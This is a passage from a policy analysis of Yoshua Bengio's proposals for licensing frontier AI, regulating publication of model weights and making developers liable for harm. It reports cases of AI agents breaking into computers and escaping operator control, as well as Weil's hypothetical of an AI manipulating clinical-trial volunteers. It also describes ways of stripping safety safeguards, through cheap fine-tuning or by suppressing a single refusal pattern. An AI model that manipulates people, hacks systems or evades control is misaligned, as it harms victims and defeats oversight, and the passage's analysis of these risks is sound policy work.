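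Howard's argument becomes stronger the more powerful one expects AI to be, so it is a particular difficulty for Bengio. Senator Josh Hawley raised the same fear at the hearing where Bengio testified, describing a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI and are "basically governments unto themselves" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

Bengio shares this fear, and he proposed that a substantial fraction of licensees be bound to the public good through public funding, their objectives or both, though he gave no figure. A quota alone would not be enough, because a licence is of little use without the money to train a model. At $2 per chip-hour, one training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $125 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Governments would have to fund public laboratories of that size as well as license them.

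A public purpose can also weaken over time. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and now runs its business through a for-profit company, though a non-profit foundation still has formal control. The quota would work only if the public purpose were a condition of the licence and the regulator were willing to revoke the licence of a laboratory that abandoned it. Even then, only a few organisations would have access. Bengio's proposal would make that group more varied, but it would not satisfy Howard, who objects to having a privileged group at all.

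### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Critics suspected it from the start, because Sam Altman of OpenAI was one of the best-known advocates of licensing. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", which could cement the dominance of OpenAI and Google, according to Understanding AI. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing alone would not provide effective oversight, especially if it applied only above a certain scale. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded the lobbying itself as a form of capture. They expected that if it succeeded, the companies would gain still more influence and could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand AI.

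Regulatory capture can happen without anyone planning it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which supports licensing, explains that a regulator without enough expertise has to rely on what the companies tell it. Among other remedies, it suggests using independent experts, rotating staff and making former regulators wait before they take jobs in the industry.

In September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Sceptics again said that large companies were seeking safety rules that would raise costs for smaller rivals, according to Digi24's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că reglementarea AI se apropie de un punct*. Bengio disagreed, telling The Guardian that a slowdown would "cost them financially", as quoted in The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026).

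This reply works well when the rule limits the most powerful new models, because such a limit holds back the leaders and gives their rivals time to catch up. It is weaker when the rule is a licence with a high fixed cost. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. The large company loses money at first, but it may still want the rule because it could come out ahead if the start-up closes and its customers have to go elsewhere.

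Altman has not consistently campaigned for licences either. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. A better test of regulatory capture is who writes the standards that a licence requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to set up a standards body, according to The Straits Times. If a government adopted its standards, the three companies would have set the terms on which their competitors may operate. Bengio insists that all companies must comply with future restrictions, but applying a standard equally does not help a smaller company if only a large one can afford to meet it.

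### Registers in late 2026

No major jurisdiction requires a licence to train a frontier model. The European Union comes closest to the registration that Bengio requested. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, and training can continue in the meantime.

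The United States has had no general federal duty of this kind since Trump revoked Biden's order. California has no formal register, but its disclosure rules show which companies are large frontier developers. New York goes further by requiring developers covered by its RAISE Act to register with the state from November 2026.

China has something close to a licence for deployment. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, they wait for the regulator's acceptance before launching. The rules cover public services, not training or internal use, and much of the assessment concerns whether the system's answers are politically acceptable. Critics of licensing can cite this as an example of a government using permission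 to control speech.

An American licensing requirement would have to survive court challenges. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski told Understanding AI that courts would probably strike down any law requiring a licence to generate political speech with AI, as an unconstitutional prior restraint. A compute threshold is legally safer because it does not depend on the content of a model's output. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms and their outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation. It also concludes that the government must define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the right to due process depends on that interest. A company refused a licence after spending $125 million on training would have a strong reason to fight the decision. It would have much less to lose if it needed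 the licence before training began, as Bengio proposes.

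## A regulator's decision on publishing model weights

A company with permission to train a powerful model can still make it available to anyone by publishing the weights. In December 2023, Bengio told the Senate that a regulator, not the developer's chief executive, should decide whether to publish a powerful frontier model. In July, he had proposed reserving the source code and weights of highly competent models for licence holders. His December proposal was milder because it would allow publication if the regulator approved it after weighing the advantages and dangers. He did not specify the criteria for approval.

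Bengio does not object to open source in general. He told the July hearing that the dangerous cases are "a tiny minority of all the code that's open source", and that he had advocated open source for his whole scientific career (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He then repeated Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software.

### What publication changes

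Most people use frontier models that run on the developer's computers. At the same hearing, Amodei explained that this lets the developer watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do. The developer can't do any of this with copies that other people run. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a released model and that users can get around its built-in safeguards by training it further.

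Further training is cheap. Bengio's example was Llama 2, which Meta had published that July. Researchers removed its safety protections for a few hundred dollars. The largest version has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. Retraining it on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 200,000 times less. At the chip speed and price used earlier, one chip could do this in three hours for $6. Preparing the examples and repeating failed attempts would cost more than the computing.

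Bengio also argued that governments would lose track of the models. Once copies are on many machines, nobody can report where they are or what people are doing with them. Limits on training compute would also lose their effect, because changing a finished model takes very little compute.

Anyone with the weights can also build an agent by running the model in a loop, and can leave out the logs, monitoring and off-switch that Bengio wants. They may not need a data centre. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

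The risk of misuse alone justifies such a rule. Autonomous agents strengthen the case because, while police can arrest a person who misuses a model, there may be nobody who can stop an agent that has escaped its operator.

### What researchers would lose

More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in 2023, including LeCun, Narayanan and two researchers from Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN panel with him, also signed. The signatories argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that proprietary models have vulnerabilities too. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". But they said they disagreed about how to release open models, so someone could sign the statement and still accept Bengio's rule for a few extreme cases.

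Withholding weights would most directly hurt interpretability research, which studies what a model computes internally. Researchers record the activity of a model's units while it answers, change some of that activity and see how the answer changes. They need the weights to do this because a commercial interface usually returns only text. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open models and found that refusing a harmful request depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When they suppressed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing.

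That discovery showed how fragile the safeguards were and gave everyone a way to remove them without retraining. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* reports that anyone can download guardrail-free versions of leading Chinese models from Hugging Face. Security researchers use these versions to find vulnerabilities without depending on a company's hosted model.

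Reproducibility would also suffer, because another laboratory needs the same model to repeat an experiment exactly. Companies change and retire their hosted models, sometimes without warning. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A scientist with a downloaded model could have kept using it, but so could a criminal, because the government could not have shut off downloaded copies.

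Poorer countries have even more to lose from restrictions on open models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on proprietary ones, according to an article in Just Security, an American online journal. They instead adapt open models to their own languages and laws.

Restricting publication might also exclude the wrong people. Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that the most powerful models would end up with those rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. A ban on publication therefore needs strong security at the companies that keep the weights, or spies and criminals will have models that honest researchers are not allowed to examine.

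### The marginal-risk framework

How much danger an open model adds depends on what an attacker could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk and set out steps for assessing it against closed models and older tools such as search engines. An assessor describes the threat, then estimates how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most had skipped some of the steps, and the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk.

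The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, was then studying published weights for President Biden. During its consultation, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised a letter urging "great caution" about regulating publication. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

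Some of that evidence came in October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The model did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An open model can add risk even if a closed model is equally capable, because the closed model's developer could block the request or suspend the customer.

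The framework also works less well for a regulator who judges releases one at a time, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten models that each help attackers a little more may all pass, even though the regulator would have rejected the tenth if it had come first. The framework was also designed to assess misuse, and search engines and textbooks are a poor baseline for an autonomous agent because they do not pursue goals.

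A regulator can later reverse a refusal but cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, and marginal risk does not capture this advantage of Bengio's rule. By the earlier calculation, society should approve a system only if the probability that it is dangerous is below B/(B + L), where B is the benefit lost by blocking a safe system and L is the loss from approving a dangerous one. Suppose an open model would bring steady benefits over ten years that total L. If a refusal were permanent, B would equal L, and the regulator should approve any model with less than a 50% chance of being dangerous. If the refusal lasts six months, B is a twentieth as large, and the limit falls to about 5%.

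A short delay is easy to defend, but short delays can add up to a permanent ban. The public will blame a regulator for a disaster caused by a model the regulator approved, but will hardly notice the research that a refusal prevented. This bias toward refusal would be smaller if each review had a deadline, after which the regulator had to give new reasons for refusing.

### Access without publication

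Researchers can study a model's real weights without anyone publishing them. A secure computer could hold the model and run approved experiments with full access to its internal activity, and only the results would leave. The weights have to stay on that computer because even a restricted release can leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week.

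Another option is to release a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, and looked for misuse between releases. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but the largest model is still published in the end.

Secure access to unpublished weights would preserve much interpretability research and some reproducibility, but it would do little for a company or ministry that wants to run an adapted model itself. Whoever approves the experiments could also reject requests from critics, so the developer should not make the final decision on which experiments to allow.

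Most academic models could escape the rule if the threshold were high enough. One example is BLOOM, a fully open language model that the BigScience research consortium released in July 2022, according to Chatham House. Training it took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, around a twenty-fifth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. However, Bengio also worried that a rich bad actor could use university code to train a much larger model. He wanted universities to set up AI ethics boards like those in biology and medicine. These boards would affect academics however high the threshold was.

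A threshold based on compute would also exempt many of the models that worry Bengio most. Epoch AI estimates that leading open models released between May 2025 and January 2026 by DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier and took perhaps eleven times as much compute. A regulator who wants to cover such models but exempt universities has to test what the models can do. Bengio's July proposal suggests a similar approach, since it refers to competence.

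Bengio concedes that closed models can concentrate power. He told the Senate in December 2023 that a single closed system far ahead of the rest could leave democracies defenceless if an authoritarian government seized it, somebody leaked it or it escaped control. He proposed a group of government-funded non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would share information. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, also accepts that the dangers are real, but objects that a handful of companies now decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them.

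Bengio has since applied the principle behind his rule to closed models as well. When Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos in spring 2026, he objected to "private individuals" deciding the fate of everyone else's infrastructure, according to JBizNews' *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*. His objection is consistent with the rule, since a chief executive who withholds a model from a country's banks is also making a decision that affects the public. But the regulator would then also have to choose who may use a powerful closed model.

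### American policy since 2025

The United States has moved away from Bengio's rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the controls in May and in July adopted an action plan that encourages open models.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Three people familiar with the policy said that it would not cover open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The government was exempting models that nobody can recall after release, although it had restricted two closed models that same summer. The exemption had some basis, because open models were still less capable than the best American products, but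 an exemption for all open models will remain in place when they catch up. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, banning open models would be a terrible idea, but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

Commercial interests explain some of the disagreement. Jensen Huang, who leads the chip maker Nvidia, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" in a letter whose signatories included Microsoft and Palantir. Amodei disagreed with parts of the letter and warned that capable open models could help people make biological weapons. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* notes that open models create more customers for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. In November, a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support"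 for open weights. Huang still told House lawmakers that both open and closed models need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards".

The European Union does not require developers to get permission before publishing a model. Its AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but the order would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

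### What could one country achieve?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. In October 2026, it estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. These estimates rely on benchmarks, which developers can train for, so the gap in practical work may be larger.

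The lag limits how long a national rule can delay public access to a model's capabilities. Suppose an American company wants to publish its best model on launch day, and the regulator refuses. Based on Epoch's average, somebody abroad will publish a comparable model about four months later, or six to seven months later if the comparison is of cyberattack capability. If the American model is no better than the open models already available from China, the refusal causes no delay.

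Several months can still be useful. Software companies could use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Developing and distributing a vaccine would usually take longer.

Refusing publication might also help preserve the lag. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusation is true, publishing the stronger model's weights would help them more than its outputs do. The United States also controls access to many of the chips that foreign developers need, and in November it restricted remote use of them (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). Bengio suggested in 2023 that countries might exclude from the AI supply chain those that refuse to sign safety agreements. Export controls on open models look less promising. Another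 Just Security article argues that they would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access without doing much about risks from abroad.

A rule that stopped only American releases could also make users less safe. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which prompts bypassed the safeguards of Chinese models far more easily than those of American ones. It proposes that American laboratories publish capable models on a regular schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, antitrust law would let the laboratories cooperate on security.

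This is closer to Bengio's rule than it sounds, because an outsider would still have to clear each model before release. But the laboratories would have promised to publish, so evaluators would be under pressure to approve. Bengio's regulator could refuse for as long as the danger lasted, but after about four months the refusal might no longer protect anyone. An agreement with China would extend that period more than a stricter American rule could, because Chinese companies publish most of the models that would end it.

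## Liability for harm caused by frontier models

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful from the start, because they expect to have to pay for harm they cause. Courts usually order compensation only after the harm is done, whereas a regulator can refuse permission before a model does damage. In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked governments to make companies liable for harms from frontier systems "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented", Insurance Journal reported. Some companies replied that they would face disproportionate liability risks.

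Bengio made the case for liability at a Montreal conference a year later, as reported in *AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024). He said that governments would not have to tell companies precisely how to develop AI, because the companies' scientists and lawyers would know that they could be sued if they did not act reasonably, given the current understanding of the risks. He thought this would stimulate innovation. He also named liability and transparency as two main strengths of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that September.

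Liability avoids one difficulty with requiring proof of safety, because no official has to decide in advance what evidence is good enough. But after an accident, a court may still have to decide what a careful company would have done.

### Negligence and strict liability

Both statements describe negligence, under which a company pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, rather than strict liability, under which it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Bengio's November 2025 proposal for compulsory insurance, modelled on nuclear power, suggests strict liability, because most countries with nuclear plants make the operator pay regardless of fault. But insurance can cover either kind of liability, so the safest reading is that he asked for negligence in 2023 and 2024 and that his later proposal is compatible with both rules.

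American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, after the man in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner owes a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × loss

The barge's owner had to bear part of the loss because keeping somebody on board during working hours would have cost little and accidents were likely in a crowded harbour. If a precaution reduces the risk of an accident without eliminating it, the probability in the formula is the size of that reduction.

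In practice, courts don't apply this test to everything a defendant does. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs somebody over with a large SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. If a developer does the usual safety training and testing, a court is unlikely to hold it liable when a criminal gets around the safeguards and runs a huge internet scam, even if the engineers knew the safeguards were weak. The court probably won't ask whether the company should have trained or released the model at all.

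Under strict liability, the developer has to consider that question itself, because it pays for the harm either way. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain risky even when people are careful. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage from flying rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger pays for its bites. Weil thinks courts should apply the same rule to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands. DT Next's *Product liability*, a newspaper editorial, cites the law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation. Many American states later returned to negligence as flying became safer and more common, so strict liability for frontier AI need not be permanent either.

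Both rules can deter too little when a loss would exceed the developer's assets. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion, so under Hand's formula the developer must take any precaution that would remove the risk for less than that. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can't pay more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would do better financially to skip a $200 million precaution, even if it were certain to lose in court after a disaster.

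Investors may value the developer far above its assets, which gives its owners more to lose. But even if they stood to lose $500 billion, they would bear only half of the expected loss. This is one reason for compulsory insurance, which can make a company pay for such a risk in advance.

Negligence can give a firm that cannot pay in full a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it reduces the developer's expected payment from $50 million to $25 million, which saves less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, a developer that takes every precaution the law requires pays nothing after an accident, so it saves the whole $50 million and has a reason to buy the precaution. This advantage depends on a court knowing which precautions existed and what they would have achieved, which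 is difficult to establish for a technology that its own developers don't fully understand.

### When an agent does the damage

An agent chooses its own steps, so its developer may not be able to predict them in detail. In negligence cases, however, courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Suppose an agent told to raise an online shop's sales breaks into a competitor's database. After the incidents of 2026, frontier developers can hardly claim that hacking by agents is unforeseeable. They would have a better defence if an agent did a kind of damage that no one had thought of. Even Weil's version of strict liability covers only foreseeable harms that arise from the dangerous nature of the activity.

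It may be harder to say what reasonable care would have been. Chris Painter, who leads the testing organisation METR, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail in many cases. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. A court can't easily blame a developer for omitting supervision that nobody knows how to provide, so under a negligence rule the victim may have to bear a loss that the developer would bear under strict liability. Bengio's belief that agents are unusually hard to control is therefore a better argument for strict liability than for the negligence rule he described.

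Several parties may also share responsibility. One company trains the model, another builds it into a product, and a customer gives it a goal and access to a bank account. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but it lost. In June 2026, a German court likewise held Google liable for its AI search summaries, although Google argued that users could check them.

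Schneier's principle resembles the rule that employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. It fits a company whose chatbot misinforms a customer. It fits less well when an agent does something its user would never have wanted, since employers can often avoid liability when an employee was pursuing his own purposes. The user also can't retrain the model or inspect its weights. A rule that makes only users pay would give the developer a reason to improve the model only if users could recover the money from the developer or switched to another one. Senator Hawley's plan would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

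An agent may also cause harm during testing, before anyone has bought it. Hawley calls agents products, but product liability generally begins when a company puts a product on the market. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on emergency shutdowns rather than liability, has the same gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

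Strict liability for dangerous activities does not depend on a sale, so a company that uses dynamite pays for the damage even if it sells none. A laboratory that tests its agents carelessly can also be liable for negligence. But American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which can be most of a company's losses when someone breaks into its computers.

### Weil's damages for near misses

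Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. He proposes adding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug company's clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A more cunning system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to escape human control. Weil would make the company responsible compensate the patients and also pay for the catastrophe it had risked.

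The size of the extra payment depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. In the earlier example, the developer could pay only $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss, leaving $950 billion unpaid. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, an extra $950 million for each one covers the gap, which the developer can afford. If there are only ten, the extra payment rises to $95 billion each, which is more than the developer has. Since the developer can pay at most $50 billion each time, covering the gap takes at least 19 near misses per catastrophe.

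Covering the risk of human extinction through punitive damages would require far more near misses. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they assess new regulations. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people amount to $80,000 trillion, and a developer with $50 billion would have to face about 1.6 million near misses for each extinction. Weil concedes that his method may not deter the most extreme risks, and that governments may need to approve models as they approve drugs if near misses are rare. Bengio's argument about deception implies that they may be rare for the most dangerous agents. In that case, governments would have to require proof of safety before release, because punitive damages would not be a sufficient deterrent.

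There has been more warning than that with the agents of 2026. Within a few months, AI companies disclosed several break-ins by their models, none of them catastrophic. Weil's method could apply to incidents like these, but it would also give companies a reason to hide near misses, because they could avoid paying if the victim never learned who was responsible. His proposal therefore needs something like the mandatory incident reporting that Bengio asked for at the Security Council. The proposal also doesn't cover near misses without a victim, because nobody can sue over an agent that tried to escape and failed.

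American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. If the patients in Weil's example received $10 million in compensation, punitive damages could rarely exceed $90 million, although the calculation might put them at $950 million. The Court has allowed judges to consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil's case. But judges would then need to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and nobody can yet do that reliably. Weil calls for research on how to make such estimates.

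Weil responds to concerns about innovation by arguing that strict liability slows a developer only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. This is true if the developer receives most of the benefits. Suppose a model would be worth $10 billion to society, the developer would earn $2 billion of this, and the expected damage is $3 billion. Strict liability would stop the release, even though society would have gained a net $7 billion. The usual remedy is a subsidy or prize for the benefits that developers can't charge for. Weil proposes this for safety research, which companies neglect for the same reason.

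### Slow courts and published weights

Courts may act too late even if the company can pay. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) recalls an exchange with Hawley at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies, and Marcus said that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation was powerful and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

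The threat of a lawsuit can influence a company long before any verdict, but only if its lawyers can roughly predict what a court will decide. American courts have hardly begun to decide cases about harm caused by AI. DT Next mentions two lawsuits, one by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University, who claims that ChatGPT helped the suspect plan it, and one by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after talking with a Character.AI chatbot. Both cases concern conversations, so they may offer little guidance on who pays for harm caused by an autonomous agent. If Bengio is right that human-level AI could arrive within years, developers may make their most important decisions before clear precedents exist.

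Publishers of open weights face a different problem, because they can't see how others change their models. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold a developer liable for harm done with a modified version of its model. Defenders of open models call this unfair, and their objection is reasonable under strict liability. A company that sells access can charge each customer a little more to cover the risk, while a publisher of free weights has no such income and no control over the copies. The objection is weaker under negligence, because the publisher can easily foresee that someone will remove the safeguards, as researchers did with Llama 2.

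Universities might stop releasing models if they could be held liable for the harm those models cause. They gain no revenue from publication, and their lawyers would worry about even a small chance of a ruinous claim. Bengio and his co-authors can reply that they asked for liability only for frontier systems, which universities can rarely afford to train. That reply is sound as long as "frontier" has a clear legal definition and courts don't extend the same reasoning to smaller models.

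Liability can also fail to cover risks created by publishing a model. If a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, the leading developers may release new products too hastily in response. Weil points out that someone harmed by one of those products could not plausibly sue the company that published the original model. Victims would also have no claim for harms spread thinly across society, such as election interference. Bengio's proposals on licensing and publication would still be necessary to address these dangers.

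### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary. In return, participating developers would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) over what customers do with their models. They would remain subject to other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights.

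Ball wants several certifiers to compete. He thinks a single government regulator would adopt new technology too slowly, receive too little money from Congress, and attract lobbying from professions that AI might replace, such as lawyers and teachers. A certifier would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because individual models change almost every week. Private bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, who fear antitrust investigations if they share it directly.

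Ball wants developers to bear at least some of the cost of the harm they make possible, but not through tort law. He opposes punishing only users. If criminals used agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue every case, while the model's developer might have little duty to prevent the next 10,000.

Ball's proposal would protect developers from liability in exchange for certification. If Weil is right that current law rarely holds developers liable when they follow normal practice, they have little reason to seek that protection. Strict liability would give them a much stronger reason, so the two proposals could work together better than Weil and Ball's disagreement suggests.

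Another problem with Ball's plan is that it protects certified developers from liability for misuse by customers, which is hard to separate from an agent's own misbehaviour. If a user asks an agent to get a competitor's prices and the agent breaks into the competitor's servers, the developer will blame the user for misusing it, and the user will say that nobody asked the agent to do that. Unless the law clearly distinguishes the two, certified developers may also be protected from claims over agents that escape control, and victims may be left with claims against users who can't pay.

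Competing certifiers might also lower their standards to win customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high grades to risky mortgage investments whose issuers paid their fees. Ball's safeguards against such a "race to the bottom" include government oversight of the certifiers, but that oversight would need some of the expertise he doubts a government regulator can acquire.

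Publishers of open weights would struggle to qualify for the protection because they have little control over their models after release. Ball thinks the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk in 2025, but that this could change. He has no solution to the problem.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's main liability law for AI is a revision of its Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

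For dangers from autonomous agents, the directive has several gaps:

- Only people can claim, so a company whose servers an agent breaks into cannot.
- A developer can escape liability by showing that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, which excludes much of the harm that occurs in testing.
- A developer can usually also escape by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a good defence for an agent with a hidden goal, though member states may remove it.

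The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This should protect most universities that publish models for free. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product becomes liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away weights to win customers for its other services, or publishes them under a licence that restricts their use.

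The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have kept the requirement of fault, but it would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. It could have helped harmed companies as well as individuals. The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it lets the Commission fine developers but does not compensate their victims.

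Some members of the European Parliament want new rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in the law after the incidents of 2026. He added that the public and European businesses lacked full protection when large companies ran harmful experiments. But Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

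The United States relies mainly on state tort law, much of which judges have developed case by case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that this makes tort law flexible enough for new technology. He still encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also warned that prosecutors may struggle to apply hacking laws, because some require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

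*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 1 October 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that tries to solve the problem of intent. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable for an agent's hacking if they knew, or had reason to know, that it could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block such conduct (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

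The bill's test for developers is much closer to negligence than to the strict liability Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not have to pay even if its agent shut down a hospital. The words "had reason to know" matter because a law that punished only actual knowledge would reward companies for not testing their agents. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the patients in Weil's example.

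Two other proposals were still drafts when reporters described them:

- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
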